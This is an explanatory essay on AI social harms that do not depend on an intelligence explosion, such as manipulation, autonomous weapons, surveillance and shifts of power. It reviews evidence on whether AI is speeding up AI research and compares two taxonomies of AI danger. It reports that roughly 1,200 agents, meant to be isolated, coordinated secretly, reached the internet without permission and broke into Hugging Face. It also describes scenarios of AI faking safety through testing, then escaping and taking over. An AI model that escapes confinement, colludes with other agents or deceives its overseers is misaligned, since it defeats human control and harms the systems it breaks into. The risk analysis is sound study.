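# Social harms of advanced AI without a singularity: manipulation, warfare and shifts in power

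## What are these harms, and what does "without a singularity" rule out?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause social harms, meaning damage to how a society forms beliefs, settles conflicts and shares power. A political campaign could fill a country's online debates with fake citizens. An army could let software choose its targets, or a ruler could replace reluctant police with machines that follow any order. People could do all of this with AI that falls well short of outthinking humanity.

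Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a machine that outthinks humanity. The usual story begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each better version speeds up the next improvement. If this loop runs fast enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was calling this moment the "Singularity" by 1993, as Farrell and Shalizi (2026) recount in *AI as Social Technology*. In Vinge's version, machines reach the human level and quickly surpass it, after which humanity either dies out or acquires godlike servants. Farrell and Shalizi think it a scandal that a dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. The word has since picked up other meanings, but here a singularity means an intelligence explosion together with the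 break in history that people expect from it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is serious damage to human well-being worldwide, although Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who drew up a well-known classification of AI dangers, use the term only for extinction or the end of civilisation. A social harm can be an existential or global catastrophe, but most are neither. Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss narrow AI, which lacks general human-level ability but may be superhuman in one domain, as chess programs are.

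### The test

A harm without a singularity is one that would still occur if AI kept improving but its progress never became self-accelerating. This test applies to manipulation, warfare and shifts in power.

The test rules out an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't limit how capable AI can become. People often confuse the two and take "no singularity" to mean "nothing much better than a chatbot". AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) already do startling things without an explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its internal agents to work on cybersecurity exercises, each supposedly cut off from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company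 that hosts AI models. Any harm that agents like these can do to a society passes the test, and so does any harm their successors could do after another ten years of steady progress.

Even superintelligence might arrive gradually. A 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI*, considers a case in which models never exceed human level but computing power keeps growing. As Xinzhiyuan's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes it, a thousand copies of such a model, multiplying tenfold every year, would become a hundred million in five years, and that many fast-thinking copies sharing what they know would amount to a superintelligence. This route doesn't require AI to redesign itself, though the paper also lists obstacles to it.

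A scenario can also pass the test if AI helps to build AI, as long as the help does not compound. Better chips have long powered the tools that design better chips, and people don't call that an explosion. If AI made research twice as fast and the rate then stayed there, progress would be faster but otherwise ordinary. A scenario fails the test if it depends on compounding. For example, a company's model might go from useful to unstoppable in a few weeks because each version builds a better one, and take control before anyone outside the company notices.

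### Three hard cases

Suppose a militia releases several thousand small armed drones over a city, and they pick out and kill people by themselves. The attack needs only cheap aircraft, explosives and software that recognises a human figure, so it easily passes the test. It would be an atrocity, but even if it killed everyone in a city of a million, roughly one person in eight thousand worldwide would have died, so it would be neither an existential nor a global catastrophe. It could set off something larger, such as a war, in which case the classification should apply to the war.

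A nuclear war that begins on machine advice could fall into any class of harm, from regional disaster to existential catastrophe. A decision-support system is software that recommends actions to a person who makes the formal decision. Suppose one mistakes a missile test for an attack and advises a launch, and the person agrees. Two warheads on two remote bases would be a regional disaster. Several hundred on cities could cause a global catastrophe by ruining harvests and trade across the world. The war would be existential only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild. The same software could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the arsenal and what the commanders do after the first launch, so a machine's intelligence is a poor guide to the size of the harm it can start.

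A dictatorship that AI surveillance keeps in place is hard to classify. The government reads every message, follows every face and breaks up each opposition group before it forms. None of this requires an intelligence explosion. It is existential only if it is permanent and costs humanity as a whole most of its future, which a lasting tyranny in one small country would not do. But nobody can observe permanence. In its tenth year, a regime that will fall after fifty looks just like one that will never fall. Anyone who calls the dictatorship existential therefore has to argue that it is locked in, meaning practically impossible to reverse, and explain what would stop people from reversing it.

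### Is AI progress already accelerating itself?

A harm can pass the test whether or not an explosion is coming, but the odds of an explosion still matter because they affect how long societies have to prepare. Experts were already divided on those odds in 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, an account by Newman, Khan and colleagues of a July 2025 workshop, reports that some observers saw AI's growing part in AI research as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

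Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe how an intelligence explosion would work. Once AI can do research as well as an expert, and costs about as much to run as it does today, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This workforce would produce better and more efficient AI, which would enlarge the workforce, and the cycle would repeat.

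Whether the cycle takes off depends on a number they write as *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* counts how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Assume that AI does all the research, so that a doubling in efficiency also doubles the workforce:

- If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
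- If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at its old rate.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

That condition is very uncertain. The calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and training a leading model can take three months or more, however skilled they are. According to one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do, and want companies to report the data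 that would settle the question.

Companies mostly publish data on how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are steep rises, but a lab can hand much of its coding to AI without getting much faster.

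Google's statements about the speed of its AI progress seem at first to contradict each other. In October 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

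Part of the conflict is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, which many AI systems could do without any runaway loop. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it much more strictly in its *Technical primer* (2026), as full automation of the process with no human intervention needed. Kavukcuoglu also said that nothing big had changed overnight. In the Arabic edition of the interview, Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, he credits investments that the laboratory chose six or seven months earlier and that produced results one after another.

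Both statements could be true. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep up its pace. AI could supply the extra effort, and so be a major factor in progress, while the trend line stays straight. Where the two statements conflict, the October index deserves more weight, because Kavukcuoglu was speaking after a run of product launches, at a company eager to show that it had caught up with its rivals.

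The figures from Anthropic are harder to reconcile with steady progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of the company on 5 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably explained most of the difference. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks an intelligence explosion would probably end very badly, extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a year, but calls the extrapolation naive. A doubling is a large change, but we can't infer from one increase whether the next will be bigger.

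The acceleration is hard to find outside the companies. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August research note, examines long public records of improvements to algorithms. Two of these records, for training a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10), include contributions from AI, but neither shows a clear upward bend like those the note finds for software vulnerabilities and mathematics. Its authors found this puzzling because another team had reported in January that a simple model, at trivial cost, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried.

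Perhaps AI is good at improving an existing method when it has a score to raise, but worse at inventing a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

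AI is probably speeding up AI research in at least one company, but no public evidence yet shows the speed-up compounding. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but they write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for one. They think newer systems are likely approaching it. There has been no singularity yet, so every harm AI has done up to December 2026 meets the "without a singularity" condition.

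### What sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI is a transformative technology, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They place themselves on a chart that scores how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its use. They observe that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, score high on potential and low on obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and rules tend to do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to score high on both.

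In their example, medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so cures would arrive more slowly than discoveries. They see this delay as the starting point for work on whether trials could be faster. The view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They do not dismiss self-improvement, and they plan repeated tests of whether agents can do open-ended research. In the first of these, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

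The opposing argument is that an intelligence explosion would bring the same harms sooner, and faster than institutions could absorb them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask the reader to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought and official timetables would not speed up to match, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

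Kapoor and colleagues could accept that all of this would be dangerous and still doubt that inventions would spread so quickly. Chan and colleagues concede some of that doubt. They say experiments, supply chains and regulation might hold back even superhuman AI, and that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, which would give societies more time. But they also believe that an explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one. That harm passes the test only when a state builds its lead over years of ordinary work rather than through the runaway loop.

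The main disagreement is over whether the obstacles slow harms as much as they slow benefits. Chan and colleagues give a reason to think they often do not. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The same seems true of social harms, though to varying degrees. A propagandist with a language model doesn't need a regulator's approval or retrained staff. An army that wants autonomous weapons has to find a budget, sign contracts and train its soldiers, and a ministry that wants to watch a whole population has to get its own departments to share their records. Organisational obstacles probably delay the army and the ministry more than the propagandist.

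## How do Yampolskiy and Turchin classify the ways AI can become dangerous?

Two classifications from the 2010s cover AI dangers in general, including ones as different as a propaganda campaign and a nuclear war started on a computer's bad advice. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies systems by when and why they became dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, classify catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose choices and actions cause them.

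These are separate proposals, although their authors read each other's work. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, credits Alexey Turchin with several of his examples. Turchin drew a chart in 2015, *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and later expanded it into the article he wrote with David Denkenberger. Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy for ideas and describe his grid as similar to theirs but coarser.

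### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy thinks the film scenario, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels against humanity, is probably the least likely way for AI to become dangerous. He sorts the alternatives by stage and by cause. The stage is whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment (its release for use). One cause is internal, a change the system makes to itself. The other three are external, and they are people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, and accidents of the system's surroundings, which he calls the environment. Two stages and four causes give eight cells, labelled a to h. The examples below are his.

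| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | a. A military builds a robot soldier | c. Designers give a system goals that disregard human safety | e. Astronomers extract an unfriendly AI from an alien signal | g. A "seed" AI improves itself and develops goals of its own |
| **After deployment** | b. A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI, which then tries to cause cancer | d. A user gives a badly thought-out order | f. A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept a system friendly | h. A superhuman AI passes every test for years, then takes over |

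Robot soldiers are only one form of deliberate harm. Before deployment, a programmer, a tester or a janitor with access could sabotage the software, and someone else could feed it bad training data. Criminals could build programs that trade on inside information or run illegal markets while shielding their makers from the law. After deployment, an attacker can do harm without building anything, by hacking a safe system, lying to it or ordering it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expected that people would one day buy AI off the shelf and "just add goals", much as they can with today's language models, and that this would make such misuse much easier.

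Mistakes in design were the most discussed danger when Yampolskiy was writing. They include ordinary bugs, misaligned goals and failure to make the system accept later corrections. Other mistakes appear only when the system is in use. A voice-controlled machine might hear "wreck a nice beach" when its user said "recognize speech". An artificial lawyer might find a dangerous loophole, or artificial accountants might bring down an economy.

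The environment cells contain the strangest examples. Besides alien signals, Yampolskiy mentions uploaded animal minds and the unexpected results of running junk DNA as a computer program. He concedes that a cosmic ray is very unlikely to turn a friendly AI hostile, but includes the possibility because its probability isn't zero.

Most of the dangers in the "independently" column depend on recursive self-improvement, so they don't count as harms without a singularity. But some don't require an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy observes that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe, and that a system can pick up antisocial behaviour from bad data, as IBM's Watson did when it learned to swear. The dangers in the six cells for external causes don't require an explosion either, apart from a few examples that involve very advanced AI.

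### Is deliberate malice the worst case?

Yampolskiy's main argument is that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type. A malicious designer can build in any flaw that a careless one might leave by accident, and can combine as many as they like. Most work on AI safety at the time concerned poorly designed systems, and he wanted more attention for systems designed to do harm.

Yampolskiy also considers deliberately malevolent AI the hardest kind to defend against. Better engineering can remove mistakes, but it doesn't help when the engineer intends the harm. Some writers hope that a benevolent superintelligence will arrive early and stop anyone from building a malevolent one. Yampolskiy replies that the malevolent one may come first, or that the benevolent one may not be powerful enough. He expects that very little can be done to prevent people from purposely creating malevolent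 AI until the law treats it as a crime.

Yampolskiy's focus on malice also gives him an answer to critics of AI safety research, who argue that the feared dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear in finished systems. That objection doesn't apply to a robot built to kill people, because its designers intended the harm.

The argument proves less than he claims. It shows that the worst possible malicious system is at least as bad as the worst possible accident, but not whether malice or mistakes will do more harm in total. Mistakes could do more if they are much more common, or if careful companies own the most capable systems and malicious people have only weaker ones.

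Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for social harms than for a rogue superintelligence, because somebody usually wants what the system does, such as a campaign seeking votes or a ruler trying to find out who is organising a protest. He reasons similarly about weapons. In 2015, people still approved each decision by a military robot or drone to kill, but Yampolskiy said this was a logistical rather than a technical limitation and could be removed at any time.

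AI can shift power or put people out of work without anyone intending it. Yampolskiy mentions technological unemployment only in his conclusion, as a mild type of danger, and doesn't give it a cell in his table.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's levels and agents

In 2018, public debate about AI seemed to Turchin and Denkenberger to focus on either unemployment or the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. They set out to list everything between these extremes and found several dozen scenarios.

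The rows of their grid rank AI by power:

- **Narrow AI** includes the systems of 2018, which played games and drove cars, and "robotic brains", which would have some command of language and might run home robots or military drones.
- **Young AI** is slightly above the human level, is already improving itself and has to fight for its own survival. It begins as a "seed" that people help to improve (the grid itself has a row for human-level AI here). Then comes the treacherous turn, when it rebels against its creators. It is "jailed" while they still confine it, and "hidden" once it has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over.
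- **Mature AI** has taken over the Earth as a singleton, a single power with no rivals, and may later spread through the galaxy.

Only narrow AI fits the category of harm without a singularity, along with a variant that Turchin and Denkenberger discuss separately, in which technical difficulties or a permanent ban keep human-level AI from ever becoming superhuman. They expect danger to peak later, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power. In *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, Turchin had called human extinction before self-improvement unlikely. By 2018, he and Denkenberger worried that researchers were neglecting the dangers of narrow AI, which are nearer and which the methods proposed for controlling a superintelligence would not solve.

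The columns divide catastrophes by agency. The grid has ten, which fall into the groups below.

| Whose agency | Examples with narrow AI | Whom prevention concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A wrong command to a robotic army | Programmers and operators |
| Human terror | Swarms of killer drones | Hackers, hostile states, doomsday cults |
| "Rational" risk-taking | Early adoption of untested AI | Owners of AI companies, ambitious scientists |
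| The AI itself, or its relationship with people | Ransomware that pays people to improve it | AI safety researchers and the companies that employ them |
| Interaction of many agents | An economy that runs without people | Society as a whole |
| No agency | A super-addictive drug | No particular group |

A "rational" agent (the quotation marks are theirs) accepts a small chance of a large disaster for personal gain and ignores the fact that many others are doing the same. If a hundred companies each take an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the odds are 99 to 1 in each owner's favour, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

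Turchin and Denkenberger think the row gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, because AI's power tends to grow with time, and the column indicates where to aim prevention. If the danger comes from operators, someone should watch them. Only measures that bind every participant can end an arms race, because each is responding sensibly to the others. The two authors accept that real accidents combine many failures, from missing regulation to a distracted operator, but they argue that most accidents have one main contributor, which should get most of the effort.

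Their own example complicates this argument. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Turchin and Denkenberger first list the crash under human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, but later say that the car's ability to recognise pedestrians clearly should be improved. Both points are reasonable, which means that the best way to prevent a crash may not be to correct the person who caused it.

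The "no agency" column has a similar weakness. It includes the super-addictive drug, by which they mean entertainment as well as chemicals. A company would design and sell that entertainment, and regulators could deal with the company, but the column doesn't identify any responsible party.

### Catastrophes that need no explosion

Turchin and Denkenberger use "catastrophe" only for extinction or the end of civilisation. Their list therefore includes a rigged election or a massacre by drones only as a step towards one of those outcomes, not as a harm worth preventing for its own sake. Each scenario needs a last step from social damage to extinction or the end of civilisation, and this step is usually the weakest part.

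**Drone swarms.** A 2017 video about "slaughterbots" popularised the idea of small drones that recognise people and kill them with explosives. Turchin and Denkenberger think this scenario is unlikely to be a global catastrophe by itself. But if drones became cheap and accurate enough, swarms of them could be weapons of mass destruction, and states might race to build them as they did nuclear weapons. A drone war would have fewer barriers to escalation than a nuclear one, and an attacker could stay anonymous or make the attack look like someone else's. The race might end in an accidental world war. More probably, they think, drones would add to global instability, and some other weapon would cause most of the deaths.

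**Attacks on infrastructure.** A computer virus with some narrow AI in it could write an email that looks like part of a real conversation, trick people into installing it, and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. It might then crash aircraft into nuclear power stations or make factories release toxic chemicals. The more general danger is dependence on computers. Power stations, transport and food production once worked without them but are losing the ability to do so, and a long enough computer failure would leave people without food, heating or medicine.

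Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a virus that struck only one kind of system would not cause extinction. That would take many viruses striking at once, or one designed for maximum damage that reached nearly every computer. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies would have time to prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face have since shown that AI can find its own way into a company's systems, though breaking into one company is far from causing a worldwide famine.

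**Failure of nuclear command.** A nuclear force must be able to launch within minutes, so its commanders make almost all of their decisions in advance. An alert starts a chain of steps that leaves people very little time to think. Computer errors have been a main cause of past near misses, and quick human intervention prevented war, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Turchin and Denkenberger fear that a planning AI would choose a dangerous way to "win", such as a pre-emptive strike or nuclear blackmail. This scenario has the shortest route from a software fault to the end of civilisation, because the weapons needed already exist.

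**Election interference.** Their example is cyberwarfare against elections, such as the 2016 American election. They write that it might produce civil wars and global instability, with "some small probability" of causing civilisation to collapse. All three steps are uncertain, and they spend only a couple of sentences on them. They don't explain why a disputed election would lead to a civil war, or why a civil war in one country would spread.

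Market forces could gradually create an automated economy that keeps running with no purpose, no one in charge and no need for humans. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a kind of superintelligence without agency, although none of its parts has to be very intelligent. They think it could slowly drive humans to extinction.

**Replacement of human labour.** They compare people to a species whose niche is shrinking. They say competition and loss of habitat threaten a species more than predators do. If human labour lost its value, people might also lose their sense of worth, or live on a basic income and turn to artificial pleasures. Humanity could be like an endangered species within about a hundred years. The grid includes technological unemployment, although their introduction says the article will not discuss it. Perhaps lost jobs matter to them only where they lead towards extinction.

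**Addictive entertainment.** AI-powered entertainment, combined with technology that modifies the brain, could become so absorbing that people withdraw from normal life, die younger and have fewer children. Yampolskiy and Turchin see early signs in Japan's *hikikomori*, recluses who avoid family life, and in Facebook's news feed. This seems unlikely to end in extinction. Unless almost everyone became addicted, the rest would keep having children, and a decline over generations would leave time to respond. The broader idea that humans could slowly lose influence has stronger versions that don't depend on birth rates.

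**Computer totalitarianism.** A worldwide surveillance system could support a global dictatorship. Turchin and Denkenberger call this "data-driven" AI because its power comes from how much it records, not how well it reasons. A government might use it to unite the world by force while promising to prevent other dangers, including more advanced AI. By their definition, even a permanent tyranny would not be a catastrophe if people and civilisation survived. They note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts it as an existential risk, and add that such a complex society would be fragile and could collapse completely.

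Narrow AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The AI might help to develop other weapons, for example in biotechnology, or it might work for the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has armed forces, spies and money. There it might treat world politics as a board game, since computers already beat people at those, or search a society's data for weaknesses. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that this lead would be smaller than a superintelligence's and that using it might require a war. Their comparison with board games is also doubtful, because chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas a government has to guess what its rivals know and want.

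It could also be dangerous if advanced AI never arrives. Turchin and Denkenberger believe that superintelligence is humanity's best chance of controlling mature biotechnology, which could let thousands of biohackers make pathogens at home. If fear of superintelligence delayed a powerful global control system for decades, other global risks would grow. A world without a singularity would therefore not necessarily be safer. But they say little about how far ordinary measures, such as restrictions on laboratories and DNA sales, could control biotechnology instead.

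### Three cases on both grids

The table applies the two grids to three cases from manipulation, war and politics. Turchin and Denkenberger classify the wrong-command case themselves, and the other placements are the closest fit.

| Case | Yampolskiy | Turchin and Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|
| A government's covert persuasion campaign | On purpose, after deployment (b) | Narrow AI, human terror or "rational" risk-taking |
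| A wrong command to a drone force | By mistake, after deployment (d) | Robotic brains, human error |
| A surveillance state | On purpose (a or b), or by mistake (c) | Narrow AI, no clear column |

Suppose a government uses a commercial language model to write thousands of posts under invented names, to turn a neighbouring country against an alliance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of AI risks drawn from published frameworks, puts a very similar case, in which a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, in cell b. The model isn't broken, so a company that tested it only for errors would find nothing wrong. But if the government trained its own model for propaganda, the case would move to cell a, even though the posts and their readers might be the same.

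Turchin and Denkenberger's columns focus on the government. "Human terror" includes states that build AI weapons, but they took the idea from a category for people who want to kill everyone, and this government only wants to break up an alliance. "Rational" risk-taking fits its motives better. If the neighbour responds with its own campaign, the case becomes an interaction of many agents, and the remedy is an agreement between them.

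Neither grid accounts for how the audience responds, which mostly determines how much harm propaganda does. A campaign that nobody believes would be in the same cells as one that changes an election or one that the neighbour exposes on its first day.

If an officer means to send several hundred drones against a column of tanks but enters the wrong coordinates, and the drones attack a refugee convoy, this is a mistake after deployment on Yampolskiy's grid. His categories are useful for an investigation because they separate causes that would look alike to people on the ground. If the targeting software could never tell a tractor from a tank, the fault was in the design. If an enemy changed the coordinates, the cause was deliberate. A random hardware fault would count as an environmental cause.

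Turchin and Denkenberger's grid lists almost exactly this event, a "wrong command to robotic army", under human error. That would point to better training, or to having a second officer confirm each order. But the same row also has a cell for early adoption of untested AI. If the defence ministry had bought the drones in a hurry and left out a recall function to save money, the officer's mistake would be the lesser cause. An inquiry that looked only at the officer who typed the coordinates would leave the next officer with drones that still couldn't be recalled.

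Neither classification includes the size of the disaster, which depends on how many drones one order controls, whether anyone can call them back, and how the other side responds.

A surveillance state might link its cameras, phone records and payment data, and use AI to pick out anyone who might organise opposition. If the government commissioned the system for this purpose, the case seems to belong in Yampolskiy's cell a. If it repurposed software that a company had sold for finding lost children, cell b fits better. Yet Yampolskiy places a comparable case under mistakes in design. His example is an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce its version of Sharia law. The West would consider that AI malevolent, just as the Islamic State would consider an AI that enforces liberal democracy malevolent. He says neither system has a fault, but neither would be universally accepted. It is odd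 to call that a mistake, and the problem is that his grid requires somebody to decide what counts as dangerous. In a surveillance state, the government and its critics would decide differently.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe computer totalitarianism in their text, but it has no cell of its own in the grid. They explain that a surveillance state doesn't need highly intelligent AI, because ordinary software with enough records is sufficient. The problem is their definition of catastrophe, which would exclude a regime that ruled a hundred million people for fifty years and then fell peacefully. Neither grid can show change over time either, yet a surveillance state usually grows one database and one emergency law at a time, and each addition may look harmless when it is proposed.

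### How well do the classifications hold up?

Yampolskiy says most of the problems he lists could go in several cells, and that he put each one where it was most likely to occur. He adds that a system can acquire dangerous properties at both stages.

Slattery and colleagues chose Yampolskiy's grid as the starting point for their database because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, but they had difficulty using it to sort risks from other people's frameworks. Yampolskiy never defines "deployment", so they had to assume that it meant use by the public and not only by developers. "Cause" was so broad that it seemed to include intent and timing as well. "Environment" meant only that nobody had acted. After three rounds of revision, they replaced his eight cells with three separate questions: whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it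 came before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, now includes this revised version among its classifications.

Even in the revision, about a fifth of the risks were not clearly attributable to either a human or an AI, and 30% were not clearly intentional or unintentional. The frameworks presented 89% of disinformation and surveillance risks as intentional, but for the concentration of power the figures were 35% intentional, 33% unintentional and 31% unclear. These percentages measure how people write about risks, not how often the harms happen. Still, they suggest that Yampolskiy's distinction between purpose and mistake works well for propaganda but poorly for the concentration of power. A company can, for example, come to dominate an industry by making a series of good products, without planning to and without making a mistake.

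Turchin and Denkenberger have a different problem, because their rows also serve as a timeline based on forecasts made before modern chatbots existed. They took their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues and called them a reference, not a prediction. The respondents expected AI to outperform people at all tasks in 45 years, and about 10% of them expected human-level AI as early as 2023. On this basis, the grid has robotic brains arriving from 2024, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and a singleton around 2100.

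The order of the rows would be harder to fix than the out-of-date forecasts, which are easy to replace. Today's leading models can converse, write software and carry out long tasks, so they are hardly narrow in the sense of being good at one thing, but they aren't self-improving young AI either. In the timeline, AI escapes onto the internet only after it has begun to improve itself and has turned against its creators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a set exercise, so one of the later dangers has appeared early, whether or not that counts as a rebellion. If dangers can arrive out of order, a danger's row is a poor guide to how long people have to prepare for it.

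Neither classification assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Cosmic rays get one cell, the same as all programming mistakes, and an attack by alien AI gets one cell, the same as accidents in critical infrastructure. So a government with a limited budget could not use either grid to decide what to work on first.

Turchin and Denkenberger anticipate this objection. They argue that comparing hypotheses properly requires first listing all the plausible ones, so they leave estimates of relative probability to future work. They add that the literature contains many "orphaned" risks, which people described and then forgot because other risks became more fashionable. Estimating probabilities too early would give those risks no weight.

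This is a good reason to begin with a list, but not to wait until the list is complete, because they say it never will be. They think that most of the dangers are beyond what people can now imagine, and that some of the most serious are probably missing from the article. They also left some out deliberately to avoid giving terrorists ideas. They do sometimes make rough estimates, such as when they call a catastrophe caused by slaughterbots alone unlikely. A forecaster could do the same for every entry, add an entry for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and revise the estimates as evidence comes in.

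## How do later classifications differ, and which harms do experts rate worst?

Yampolskiy sorted AI dangers mainly by who or what sets them off, as did Turchin and Denkenberger. Later writers paid more attention to dangers that would remain whoever was in charge, such as an arms race in which each side fears falling behind. In 2025 a large panel of experts gave probabilities, which the older classifications lack.

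### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 people working on AI policy commonly divided the risks into accidents, in which a system does something unintended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both labels describe only the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They add a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and circumstances that push even competent, well-meaning people into risky choices. A risk is structural to the extent that it would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently.

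Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the railways worked as intended.

AI could affect structure in a similar way. If it helped one state find another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely even if neither state used an AI weapon.

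Structure also affects how people build AI. After the 2018 Uber crash, Turchin and Denkenberger wanted cars to recognise pedestrians better, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that this car detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

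*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that the crash can be both an accident and a structural failure, because structure is a way of looking at a risk rather than a separate category. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, only how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. One commenter objected even to the word "accident", since the engineers probably realised that they were making the car less safe. The legal terms are better. Recklessness means taking a known chance of harm, and negligence means overlooking a chance that you should have noticed.

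Calling a harm "structural" can also understate people's responsibility for it. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. A general who fields an untested weapon under pressure from rivals has still chosen to field it.

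### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers only harms to vast numbers of people and sorts them by source. Malicious use includes bioterrorism, propaganda and mass surveillance. In an AI race, armies or companies deploy unsafe systems, or hand control to them, because competitors might do so first. Organisational risks are accidents and leaks at the institutions that build and run AI. Rogue AIs are systems that people can no longer control. Only rogue AI, as the paper describes it, centres on machines far more intelligent than people, so most of the other dangers could occur without a singularity.

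They describe the four causes as intentional, environmental, accidental and internal, citing Yampolskiy. Their "environmental" category includes competition, whereas Yampolskiy's included cosmic rays and alien signals. This is an improvement because competition is widespread and governments can act on it.

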